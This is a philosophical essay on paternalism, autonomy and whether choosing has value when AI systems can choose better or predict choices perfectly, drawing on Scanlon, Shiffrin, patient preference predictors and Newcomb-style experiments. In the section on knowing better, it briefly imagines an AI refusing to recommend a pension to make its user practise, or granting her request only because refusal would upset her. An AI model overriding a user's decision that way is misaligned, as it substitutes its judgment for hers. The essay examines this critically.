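Finally, the tendency to choose wrongly must be so widespread that the argument for the law doesn't treat a particular group as inferior. This condition can fail even if an AI outperforms everyone. Suppose accountants find the best plan 88% of the time and other savers find it half the time. The accountants do slightly worse than the AI, but they have no general tendency to choose wrongly. The argument for the law would therefore rest on the other savers' mistakes and treat them as inferior, even if the law also applied to accountants.

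The government might avoid this by giving another reason for the law. Scanlon says people who resent paternalism need not resent every law that critics call paternalistic, and mentions laws on wages and hours. Cornell's example is daylight saving time. Most workers can't start an hour earlier in summer unless everyone else does, so the government can change the clocks without implying that anybody misjudges their own interests. Similarly, if a single AI-run fund would be much cheaper for everyone, but only if everyone joined, the government could make it compulsory without criticising Joan's judgment.

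The argument that taxpayers have to support people who end up with bad pensions would be less convincing. Cornell considers a similar argument, that motorcycle helmets save public money on health care. He thinks this still implies that motorcyclists make bad choices, and adds, more abrasively, that the rest of us care only because their choices affect us.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

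Suppose Joan's employer believes she is worse than the AI at picking pensions, and she agrees. It is hard to see how a true belief, based on good evidence, could be disrespectful. A common reply to those who find paternalism insulting, Begon writes in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, is that everyone reasons badly sometimes. Cornell has some sympathy with this reply, and finds it a bit arrogant to object to every instance of paternalism. But he denies that truth is a complete defence. If a stranger in the street tells a man that he is overweight, the man can object to the remark without denying that it is true.

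That shows only that it can be rude to say something true, and Joan may not mind her employer saying it. She may object instead to what the employer does next. Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism (2000) explains that objection better. As Barclay summarises it, we act paternalistically towards someone when we distrust her judgment, think our own is superior, and substitute it for hers in a matter that is rightly hers to decide. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, notes that on Shiffrin's view we can do this without being concerned for her welfare.

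The designers of Joan's AI could also be paternalistic without restricting her freedom. In one of Shiffrin's examples, somebody refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks the friend asks for help too often and would be better off learning carpentry. The designers could be paternalistic in the same way if they made the AI refuse to recommend a pension so that Joan would get the practice Mill thought people need, while leaving the whole choice to her.

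Shiffrin's account also covers interference that nobody notices. Groll imagines that Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts, although he would be very upset to find out. Ernest receives no message, so calling this an insult is a little awkward, but Sabina has still taken over something that was his to deal with. An employer that quietly corrected Joan's pension form would be doing the same.

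Someone can be right that another person is less competent and still treat her disrespectfully by acting on that judgment, because knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to decide. In *Identity Threat*, Tina is better than Ursula at choosing where to study and lets her own judgment partly replace Ursula's. Ursula may admit that Tina is her "educational superior" without admitting that Tina is entitled to guide her choices. Similarly, a 90% success rate shows that Joan's AI is good at finding pension plans, but not that her employer may enrol her in one without asking. Begon describes a similar view, on which distrusting someone's judgment may be justified, but that person's autonomy gives others an "exclusionary reason" not to act on their distrust.

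Even giving someone what she chose can be disrespectful. In a case of Groll's that Barclay retells, Bob has had a stroke and, though competent to decide, refuses an operation to insert a feeding tube. His surgeon weighs the benefits of the tube against the distress of having it forced on him, then tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want her to. Bob can reasonably reply that it wasn't her decision to make. She treated his refusal as a weighty consideration when it should have settled the matter. Her approach would be appropriate for Carl, another patient, who lacks the capacity to decide about his treatment.

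An AI could easily treat Joan as the surgeon should treat Carl. Suppose it gives her the plan she asked for because it calculates that refusing would upset her more than a better plan would benefit her. It would have refused if she had been a calmer person. She can't tell whether the system's owners trust her to choose unless she knows what it does when the calculation favors refusing.

Competence still matters, since it is the difference between Bob and Carl. Barclay argues that, for people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, letting a guardian decide often expresses more respect than treating them as the decision-maker. If a man with advanced dementia ticks a box on a pension form at random, someone who simply acts on it shows little interest in him. But Carl lacks the right to decide because he can't make decisions of this kind, even with help, not because someone else would make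 them better. Bob doesn't lose that right when the hospital hires a better surgeon, and it is hard to see why he should lose it when the hospital buys a better AI.

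## When an AI predicts the choice perfectly

Bob got the treatment he had chosen and still had a complaint, so people can object to how others reached a decision even when they like the result. To isolate that objection, suppose Joan's AI predicts exactly what she would pick, mistakes included, and chooses that instead of something better. She gets the same thing whoever chooses, so anything she loses when the AI chooses must come from not choosing it herself.

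### Four ways to get a risotto

Joan sits down in a restaurant, and before she opens the menu her AI predicts that she will order the mushroom risotto. It is right, as it always is about her. It might then do one of four things:

- It tells her that it has made a prediction, keeps the dish to itself and waits for her to order.
- It orders the risotto and tells her, leaving her free to cancel.
- It orders the risotto without asking, and she can't change it.
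- It says nothing. She orders as usual and never learns that it predicted anything.

She eats the risotto in every case, even when she could cancel. The table shows what she loses compared with an evening when nobody predicts anything. It leaves out any final value, which is value that choosing may have for its own sake.

| What the AI does | Instrumental loss | Representative loss | Symbolic loss |
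|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts and waits | None | None | None |
| Orders, but she may cancel | None | Some | Little |
| Orders without asking | None | Most | Most |
| Predicts in secret | None | None | None |

Joan loses none of the instrumental value of choosing, because she gets the dish she would have ordered. But she would do better with her old AI for her pension, because the new one, which predicts her choices perfectly, copies her mistakes.

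When the AI waits or keeps its prediction secret, her order still expresses her taste, because the prediction, like the device in Fischer's voting example, has no effect on her choice. If the AI orders for her but lets her cancel, whether the order expresses her taste depends on whether she considers cancelling. When the AI orders without asking, the risotto suits her perfectly, but she hasn't decided anything. That hardly matters with a risotto. It matters much more if an AI predicts that a husband will spend three weekends looking for an anniversary present and then buy a blue bowl, and orders the bowl on the Friday before he starts. His wife gets the same bowl, but most of what he wanted to give her was the time he would have spent looking for it.

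The symbolic loss is odder, because a restaurant's reliance on an AI that copies Joan's choices can't imply that she chooses badly. The restaurant would seem to trust her taste completely. But Walker's account also covers treatment that implies someone's wishes aren't worth hearing. If a restaurant took orders from the men and used predictions for the women, it would insult the women even though each got the dish she would have ordered.

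In the table, Joan loses nothing when an AI secretly predicts her choice, but she may still have reason to dislike it. For example, a restaurant that knew she was going to order the risotto could raise the price before she arrived. She would still make her own choice, but she would pay more for the meal.

### Predicting and causing

When the AI waits for Joan to order, the risotto comes because she orders it. Her taste causes both the prediction and the order, but the prediction doesn't bring the risotto, just as a weather forecast doesn't make it rain. When the AI orders without asking, her taste still causes the risotto to arrive, but only through the prediction, and nothing she says at the table affects what she gets.

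Having a choice, as Scanlon defines it, means that the outcome depends on how the person actually responds. When the AI orders for her, nobody gives her anything to respond to, so she doesn't have a choice in this sense. This is easy to miss because what she eats still depends on how she would have responded. A perfect AI would allow for anything that might change her mind. If the waiter was going to mention that the mushrooms were tinned, and this would have put her off, the AI would have ordered the trout.

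On Scanlon's view, a choice can be valuable without being independent of outside causes, as long as it is "connected in the right way with our actual psychology", meaning with what will please us and what we prefer and value. Brain stimulation breaks this connection, but heredity and upbringing don't, even if they cause all our preferences. So her choice can be valuable when the AI waits, even if, as some people will think, she has no real choice because it already knew at seven o'clock what she would order at eight. Scanlon credits the point to David Hume, who thought that responsibility depends on acting from one's own motives, not on acting without causes.

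Predictability is often a sign that a choice is connected to what the person cares about. Joan's friends can predict that she won't order veal because they know how she feels about calves. If she ordered it at random, they would be wrong, and the order would reflect her less. But someone who was stimulating her brain to make her order veal could also predict what she would order. So it matters why a prediction is right, and an AI that is right because it knows her taste doesn't make her order any less her own.

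The prediction is also connected with Joan's psychology, but it doesn't follow that it can replace the order. Scanlon's condition identifies which choices are worth having. It doesn't imply that anything meeting the condition is as good as a choice. For the instrumental reason, the connection may be all that matters, in which case a perfect prediction is enough. The other reasons require more than a match with her psychology.

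### Why a prediction can't simply replace a decision

A prediction is evidence about a decision, not a decision itself. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) takes this point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". In these documents, people say how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Signing one is an act, like making a promise, and doctors misunderstand it if they treat it as just a clue to what the patient wants. Similarly, if officials used a pollster's perfect prediction to install the right winner without holding a vote, she would not have been elected.

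Predicting that someone would agree also doesn't give you her permission. Suppose Joan's neighbour knows that she would lend him her ladder. If she is abroad and his gutter is flooding the kitchen, he can reasonably take it and explain later. If she is in her garden, he should ask, even though he knows what she will say. The fact that she would agree seems to count for something, but it doesn't seem to make asking unnecessary. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks such cases involve two separate concerns, non-alienation and sovereignty. The philosopher Schwan draws a similar distinction between authenticity, which requires a person's choice to be consistent with her commitments, and sovereignty, which requires her to control what is hers to control. A perfect prediction can make the result as authentic as Joan's own choice would have been, but it can't give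 her any control.

Another reply is that people can revise a decision by thinking about it, while a prediction stays fixed. This is weaker than it looks against a perfect AI, which would already have accounted for any second thoughts Joan might have. But the prediction can't replace her thinking. If she is deciding between the risotto and the trout, "You will have the risotto" gives her no reason to have it. She would learn more from hearing about the tin. And if she has no settled preference yet, there may be nothing to predict until she has thought about it. The reply is stronger against real systems, because she may think of something they missed.

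Announcing a prediction can also change the choice. Suppose the menu has only risotto and trout, and Joan is so contrary that she always orders the dish the AI didn't announce. No announcement can then be correct, though the AI can still predict her order if it keeps the prediction hidden. Her brother orders whatever the AI announces, so every announcement is correct, but we can't learn what he likes from the AI's perfect record.

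Most people are somewhere between Joan and her brother. If an AI orders the risotto and then offers to cancel it, some people will keep it just because it is on its way, so the AI can't be sure of giving people what they would have chosen on their own. It could be sure only if it kept its prediction to itself until they had answered.

### Patients who cannot answer

Sometimes patients cannot say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped one morning. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. According to Funer and Hempeler, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when doctors need a key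 decision from them.

When a patient is incapacitated, doctors usually ask a relative to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment the patient would have chosen, so it can help only with the factual question.

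Relatives aren't very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and the people who would decide for them guessed their answers. They guessed right about 68% of the time. People the patients had chosen to decide for them did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either.

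The first design for a predictor relies on what similar people want. If 90% of well-educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia while suffering from advanced Alzheimer's disease, doctors would have strong evidence about a patient who fits that description. Shalowitz and colleagues didn't have such detailed data, so they tested a crude rule based on surveys of Americans in general. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if he has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that he doesn't want it otherwise. Remarkably, the rule did as well as people who knew the patient, though it used no information about him as an individual. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, it was right 78.5% of the time, and relatives and other surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures probably exceed 68% because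 these scenarios were easier.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this idea. They suggested that doctors could discuss the prediction with relatives, follow it unless a relative objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The second option is a bit like ordering Joan's risotto and letting her cancel, except that a relative, rather than the patient, can cancel.

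The personalised design would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts, health records and perhaps her answers to questions about imagined cases. Its proponents call the result a "digital psychological twin". Doctors could ask the twin what she would want.

Researchers have so far tested something simpler. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and a third added more detail about individual preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners, who answered the same question. The partners are a better comparison than the crude American rule, whose 78.5%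 accuracy came from different questions and different people.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are more optimistic. They describe a study in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to simulate their answers to a long social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the study's figure is relative to people's own consistency. If people had repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only about 68%. Because people's answers change, a perfect predictor would also have to know which day's answer to predict.

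Nobody can properly check a prediction in the case that matters, because S can't say whether it is right. If doctors withdraw treatment and she dies, she never will, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on competent people with imagined scenarios and comparing the predictors' accuracy with that of relatives. This is fair to the predictor, since relatives face the same problem. In a small, similar study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 adults train an AI to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios, and the participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time. Some wanted it only to help them think, while others would have let it decide, in some cases with a human's approval.

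### What following a prediction achieves

Suppose a predictor were always right about patients like S. Following it would give her the treatment she would have chosen, but people disagree about whether that would respect her autonomy. Annoni argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. He would justify predictors on other grounds, such as that using them can honour a patient's identity and reduce the burden on her family. Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's own earlier instructions above any prediction, however accurate, because the instructions are an act of will. Earp and colleagues accept this ranking and agree that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences.

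A survey of German doctors, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, points out that a prediction can serve autonomy understood as authenticity but not autonomy understood as sovereignty, and that the same is true of a decision by relatives. S can't control her treatment whether her husband, her parents or a computer makes the decision. Her lack of control is a reason to regret her situation, and for people to write instructions while they can, but it doesn't count against the predictor in particular.

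Patients may also care how others work out what they want. *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (2022) is about this problem. S might have preferred her husband to decide, even if he was more likely to get it wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested a good solution, which is to let people record in advance whether they want a relative or the predictor to decide. If S had chosen the predictor, a doctor who followed it would be carrying out her decision as well as her probable preference. Earp and colleagues mention another suggestion, that a predictor could draft an advance directive for people to correct and approve while they are well. If they read the draft before approving it, the prediction would become their own decision.

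Relatives also seem to care about who decides. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience deciding for a patient supported the idea of a predictor. But a major theme of the interviews was that the people deciding, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

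Critics of the population-based design think it matters what a prediction is based on. The personalised design was partly a response to them, but Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that it fails. If a patient's emails show what she wanted, doctors and relatives should read the emails themselves, since training a model on them removes the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If the emails don't show what she wanted, the model relies on general patterns. It might use the fact that she orders Chinese food and watches horror films to predict that she would refuse life support, while sounding just like her. Marchegiani would prefer an AI that finds the relevant passages and quotes them.

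That would be a good tool, but the argument assumes that a patient's records reveal her preference either clearly or not at all. They may often contain many weak hints, such as a remark about a neighbour's stroke or a row with a doctor, none of which would settle the question alone. A model might weigh these together better than an exhausted husband could. Earp and colleagues also suggest that a personalised system could cite an old email as its reason, so that people can judge the evidence for themselves, though they would first need to check that the email exists.

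Schwan asked whether the system should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one most consistent with her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the latter. They don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient just because he would have refused it out of a morbid fear of needles. This seems humane, but a system built on that principle no longer predicts choices. A competent patient can refuse a drip because he is afraid of needles, and his doctors have to accept it. The system would overrule the same refusal once he was unconscious. The result might be better for him than what he would have chosen, but the system's designers can't defend it by saying that he would have chosen the same.

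### The blue bus and the advance directive

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares predictors with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and a somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to the other company. In a civil case Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, and the 99% figure seems easily enough for that. Yet most American courts would not find against the bigger company on such evidence, and would want evidence about this particular bus.

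Sharadin then imagines a use of predictors that nobody recommends. A patient has written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly her present circumstances. The hospital calculates a 99.94% chance that someone with her characteristics would want the care, concludes that she was mistaken about her own preferences, and provides it. She seems to have a serious complaint, but her complaint can't be that she is less likely to get what she wants. People do misjudge their own preferences, and we can raise the percentage in the example until the prediction is more reliable than she is.

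One explanation is that the hospital treats her preferences as if her age, sex and education had produced them, when she formed them for reasons. Sharadin doubts this. A guest might bring wine to dinner because his host listens to public radio and such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He need not think that the radio caused her preference. She might take offence if he just said "Well, I know you listen to NPR!", but not if he explained that he was trying to bring something she would like. On this view, relying on statistics sounds disrespectful but isn't. Sharadin leaves the question open, though he concludes that anybody who worries about the bus should worry about the patient too.

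The wine example is persuasive about statistics, but the guest doesn't overrule anyone. If the host had asked for ale and he brought wine because of her listening habits, she could fairly be annoyed. She could still be annoyed if he had studied her personally. Similarly, if the hospital had reached its 99.94% by reading the patient's diaries instead of looking up her age and education, it would have excellent individual evidence, but she would have much the same complaint. So her complaint must be mainly that the hospital treated her decision as evidence, which is the mistake Buchanan and Brock described, and not that it used statistics.

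Sharadin suggests that the patient may just want doctors to follow her directive, but he finds this wish a bit odd if they could serve her preferences better by ignoring it. He compares it to insisting on finishing a plate of food one dislikes at a buffet with endless choices. On Scanlon's account the wish isn't odd, because she may want her death to reflect her own judgment and want doctors to treat her as someone whose decisions count. Neither of these is a preference about palliative care, so doctors can't satisfy them by predicting what palliative care she would prefer.

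The case for using predictors on patients like S therefore doesn't extend to Joan. S can't answer and left no instructions, so the alternative is to rely on a relative, who guesses right about two-thirds of the time. Joan can be asked what she wants. A predictor more accurate than her husband, her mother and all her friends would be a great help if she were unconscious, but it would give a waiter no reason to ignore her when she can order for herself.

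### The dollar in the other box

Unlike S, Joan can also find out that an AI has made a prediction about her, and this may affect her choice even if nobody tells her what the prediction is. Researchers have tested something close to this with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the usual version, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

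In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran an online version with smaller sums. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. Participants knew that their choice could not change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more than taking only Box B, whether Box B was full ($4 instead of $3) or empty ($1 instead of nothing). The researchers gave no information about the AI's accuracy, and in fact it made no predictions.

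In the first study, 41 out of 100 people gave up the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 out of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in Box B. In the second study, with 601 people, 45% gave it up when the predictor was simply labelled an AI and 42% when the AI chatted with them first, compared with 15% for a random generator. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is too high, because some people gave up the dollar even without a prediction, perhaps because they liked the gamble or misunderstood the rules. The AI still seems to have had a large effect, of about 15 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

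The researchers' explanation is that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If Joan reasons this way and thinks the AI is right with probability p, she expects 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) from taking both. Taking only Box B looks better when p is more than two-thirds. But participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that rate, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14, so even by this reasoning the average participant should take both. Those who gave up the dollar also didn't expect significantly higher accuracy from the AI than those who kept it.

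Their written answers suggest that they had different reasons. One participant would normally have played safe by taking both boxes, but assumed that the AI was highly accurate and took only Box B. That does sound like someone who feels bound by a prediction. Others, like Joan in her contrary mood, wanted to prove the AI wrong. They thought the AI had predicted that they would be cautious and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty, so they gave up a dollar and got nothing.

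In a third study, 303 people considered more realistic situations. In one, a phone company's AI had decided the week before who would get a discounted plan, based on who it predicted would use little data. People then received a coupon for five free gigabytes, and using the coupon couldn't affect the decision. Across this and two similar situations, people turned down the extra option in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when human experts had made it, and 11% when there was no prediction, so the effect doesn't seem to be unique to AI.

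A fourth study repeated the box game five times and showed people the result after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% at the end. Naito and Shirado call this pattern self-fulfilling because people increasingly did what the AI predicted. A simpler explanation is that people noticed Box B was always empty and took the dollar.

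These experiments didn't test a perfect predictor. If the AI had been infallible, everybody who took only Box B would have left with $3 and everybody who took both with $1, and philosophers still disagree about what it is rational to do in that case. But the experiments do cast doubt on the row of the risotto table where the AI predicts and waits. Such an AI doesn't affect Joan's choice only if she doesn't start wondering what it expects her to order. A prediction she never hears about can't distract her. If she does hear about one, she can ask whether her order still affects anything besides what she gets to eat. If it doesn't, she can ignore the prediction when she chooses.

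## Whether choosing is good in itself

Choosing may also have final value, which is value for its own sake. The table of Joan's losses, from when her AI ordered the risotto she would have ordered anyway, left this out. If choosing has final value, she loses something every time an AI decides for her, even if it decides well and the result reflects little about her. One way to look for final value is to find a choice with no instrumental, representative or symbolic value and ask whether she still has a reason to make it herself.

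### The battery test

Joan's kitchen clock stops one evening while she is alone. She has twenty identical batteries, and she can either pick one herself or let her AI release one from a dispenser. Choosing can't get her a better battery, and it teaches her nothing. Nobody could learn anything about her from the battery in her clock. No one else will ever know who picked it, and she will have forgotten by morning, so the choice can't affect how she or anyone else sees her. She doesn't enjoy picking batteries either.

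Joan seems to have no reason left to pick the battery herself. Suppose the AI can tell that one battery will last slightly longer than the one she would take. If picking were good in itself, it would be worth losing at least a little battery life to do it. But she seems to have no reason to give up even a minute.

The test could miss a value too small to notice, and it relies on the assumption that values simply add up. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, argues that freedom has no value of its own but enables other things to have theirs. Applause, for example, is worth having only if the audience was free not to clap, but that doesn't mean there is any value in being free to clap in an empty room. If choosing works like this, picking a battery has no separate value, as the test suggests, but giving up choosing would still affect the value of other things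 for Joan.

### Saying no nine times

Thomas Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) defends a value that even choosing a battery might have. Hurka's ideal of agency is to affect the world and determine facts about it. If Joan has only one battery, she determines that it goes into the clock. If she has twenty, she also determines that the other nineteen don't. Hurka writes that someone with ten options instead of just the best one can "say no nine times" (quoted in Gustafsson 2020, *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*), and is responsible for those refusals. On this view, an AI that gives Joan only the best option deprives her of some agency, even if she would have picked that option anyway.

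Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her lower her own salary to any amount. Nobody pressures her to do it, and she ignores the offer. In doing so she turns down a great many lower salaries, but it is implausible that this does her any good. Hurka discusses the objection that options don't add valuable agency if they are trivial, meaning that they have no bearing on goals that structure days or years of a life. But a big pay cut would affect her life for years, so the extra options aren't trivial in that sense.

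Refusals seem to matter more when the rejected options are attractive. If the number of refusals mattered by itself, a shop could improve Joan's life by adding ugly sofas to its catalogue. A doctor who stays in a poor town after turning down nine jobs in the capital has done something that a doctor with no other offers hasn't. But her refusals show how much she cares about the town, so they have representative value, which the battery test is meant to exclude.

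Gustafsson also argues more generally that having a choice has no final value. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether a certain insurance policy is worth buying. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If having a choice is good in itself, being free to buy or skip the policy offers more of this good than being forced to buy it.
2. Adding a third option, to get the same policy free, can't reduce this good.
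3. Any sensible person would take the free policy, so the three options together offer no more of this good than the free policy alone.
4. So someone who simply receives the free policy has more of this good than someone forced to buy one.

The conclusion can't be right, because neither of these people has a choice. Hurka can reject the third step, since he thinks that even options no sensible person would take add some value. Someone else might reject the second step, arguing that a free policy leaves nothing worth deliberating about. But then an AI that found Joan the free policy would deprive her of something good. Gustafsson adds that the new option might be only very slightly better than the old ones. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement destroys a valuable choice without leaving the person worse off overall.

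### Freedom without a particular use

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that freedom has a value that doesn't depend on the value of the particular things a person is free to do. He calls this its "non-specific" value in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). His starting point is that people care how much freedom they have, not only which freedoms. If only particular freedoms mattered, there would be no point in asking how free someone is overall.

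Pellegrino reconstructs the argument using the example of two communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with the Party about everything and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, spends her free time campaigning for communism and is just as happy. Both live as they want, but many people will think Rose has the better life because she is freer.

This doesn't show that freedom has final value, because Rose has all three other reasons to prefer her situation. She would be much better off than Vasilij if she changed her mind. Her communism reflects her own judgment more clearly than his does, since he would have had to go along with the Party anyway. His government evidently doesn't trust him to make up his own mind.

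Pellegrino objects that, if more freedom is always better, enough worthless options would be better than a few options that include a good one. Carter can answer this because he thinks the value of particular freedoms counts too, and he could add that each extra option matters less than the one before. If the second option added 1 unit of value, the third half a unit, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total would never reach 2. No number of worthless options could then make up for losing an option worth 10.

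Something can have non-specific value and still be only a means, which is a more serious problem for a defender of final value. Money is useful even to someone with nothing particular to buy, but only because they will probably want to buy something later. Perhaps options are worth having for the same reason. If so, Joan has less reason to keep hers open as her AI gets better at predicting which ones she will want.

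### Part-author of a life

According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, an autonomous person is part-author of her own life. She is only part-author because nobody controls all the circumstances that shape a life. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) applies the same ideal to single decisions, such as choosing a career instead of drifting into one.

For Enoch, authorship requires having the final say (sovereignty) and living in line with one's deep commitments (non-alienation), with the second coming about because of the first. His example is a man who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, so the owner of his cafeteria puts it where he is less likely to notice it. He could still take the bacon, and leaving it fits his commitments, but he leaves it largely because of what the owner did. Similarly, Joan's AI might put the best pension plan at the top of her list. If she picks it only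 because it is at the top, she has had the final say and got a plan that suits her, but the AI deserves most of the credit for the fit.

Enoch nevertheless sees nothing wrong with letting others pick a pension. In a draft paper, *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, he writes that he just wants the right plan, and that handing over the decision can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Choosing a romantic partner is different. Suppose he prefers Bachelor 1, but his mother, who would choose better, prefers Bachelor 2. He can reasonably follow his own preference, because he is comparing Bachelor 1 plus autonomy with Bachelor 2 without it. But other benefits can outweigh autonomy. If he were terrible at choosing partners and his mother could guarantee him eternal bliss, Enoch thinks it might be rational to let her decide.

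As Enoch describes Raz's view, autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of something good, and it matters most when someone has several good options that can't be ranked. On this view, Joan would have little reason to insist on choosing for herself between a clearly good job and a clearly bad one, but much more reason to insist on it when choosing between music and accountancy. Enoch suspects that autonomy can sometimes be valuable even in pursuit of something bad.

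Authorship probably doesn't give people a fourth reason to choose, beyond Scanlon's three. Few choices express a person more than the choice of a partner, so representative value could explain why people want to make it themselves. Enoch's requirement that the fit be the person's own doing also closely resembles the difference between a result that fits someone and one that expresses her. And authorship gives Joan no reason to pick her own battery, since that choice is too minor to matter to the story of her life.

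In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall treats autonomy as making people's lives go better whether or not they care about it. He imagines someone who is given the life she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but who has no control over whether she gets it. Wall thinks her life lacks something even if she is satisfied with it. Representative value, by contrast, gives Joan little reason to choose if she reasonably has no interest in expressing herself. But Wall says he is assuming that autonomy has this value, not arguing for it, so someone who thinks a contented Joan has lost nothing has no reason here to change their mind.

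### What choosing costs

In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that extra choices have drawbacks and aren't always worth having. Comparing options takes time and information, and people may hold someone responsible for what she does with an option she never asked for. Class notes from Pomona College on Dworkin's article give the example of birth control and abortion, which made women responsible for deciding whether to have a child conceived outside marriage. Men then faced much less pressure to marry, though the notes leave open whether women were worse off overall. Another example is a college with a liberal drinking policy, where students who would rather not drink may feel pressure to join in.

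Wall adds that some options, like the song of the Sirens, are so enticing that people are better off without them. Wall also says that people sometimes need to close off options to lead the lives they want, for instance by marrying. The evidence on whether having many options makes people unhappy is mixed. Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice* reports that people who always look for the best option tend to be less satisfied with their lives. But *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* reports that three replications of earlier experiments, with 850 participants in total, found no such effect of having many options.

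Choosing can be good in itself even if these burdens outweigh its value. An AI can also remove much of the effort of choosing, for example by comparing four thousand sofas for Joan in seconds, but she is still responsible for the choice.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly goes further than Dworkin and denies that people's autonomy is inviolable. She points out that people eat too much, borrow too much and save too little, often at the expense of their own goals. In *Why Paternalism Is Justified* (2013), she blames cognitive biases and concludes that people should help one another decide well, even if that means coercion. She thinks the government should let people choose their own goals but may sometimes force them to take better means to those goals.

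If people choose as badly as Conly thinks, their choices have little instrumental value. Any value that choosing has in itself would then have to be large to justify letting people ruin themselves, but their mistakes can't show that choosing has no such value. A good AI adviser would make coercion less necessary, so Conly's argument would apply mainly to people who kept ignoring good advice and regretting it.

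### Is the feeling evidence?

A debunking argument tries to explain why people would believe that choosing is good in itself even if it weren't. Joan's ancestors usually knew better than other people what they themselves wanted, and cared more about getting it. Those who insisted on choosing for themselves therefore tended to do better, and they taught their children to insist on it too. Similarly, a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy may come to love the money itself. If this is why people value choosing, Joan will probably go on valuing it even when an AI always chooses better.

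This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it doesn't prove the feeling is mistaken. People may have come to care about their friends because friends shared food in hard winters, but friendship can still be good in itself for people who have plenty to eat. A defender of choice might add that people let others manage their pensions much more readily than they let others choose their partners, which a habit of insisting on choice wouldn't explain. The debunker can reply that people know their own feelings best, so choosing for themselves worked particularly well with partners. Experiments in which people pay to keep a decision don't settle whether people are right to value choosing, because they only measure how much people value it.

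Bloom and Paul (2022) discuss a similar feeling in *Uncomfortable Decisions*. They think people dislike making important decisions by impersonal procedures, such as tossing a coin or consulting an AI, even when the procedure is sensible. The paper begins with a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. When a friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight each one and add them up, she yells, "For God's sake, this is serious!"

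This discomfort is weak evidence that choosing has final value, because it largely disappears when the stakes are low. Bloom and Paul cite studies in which people were happy to toss a coin to decide between the opera and the theatre, but not to decide whose life to save. They suspect that some discomfort remains even in small decisions, since people who dislike the result sometimes toss the coin again. But someone who tosses again has discovered that she wanted the other option, which gives her an ordinary instrumental reason to choose it.

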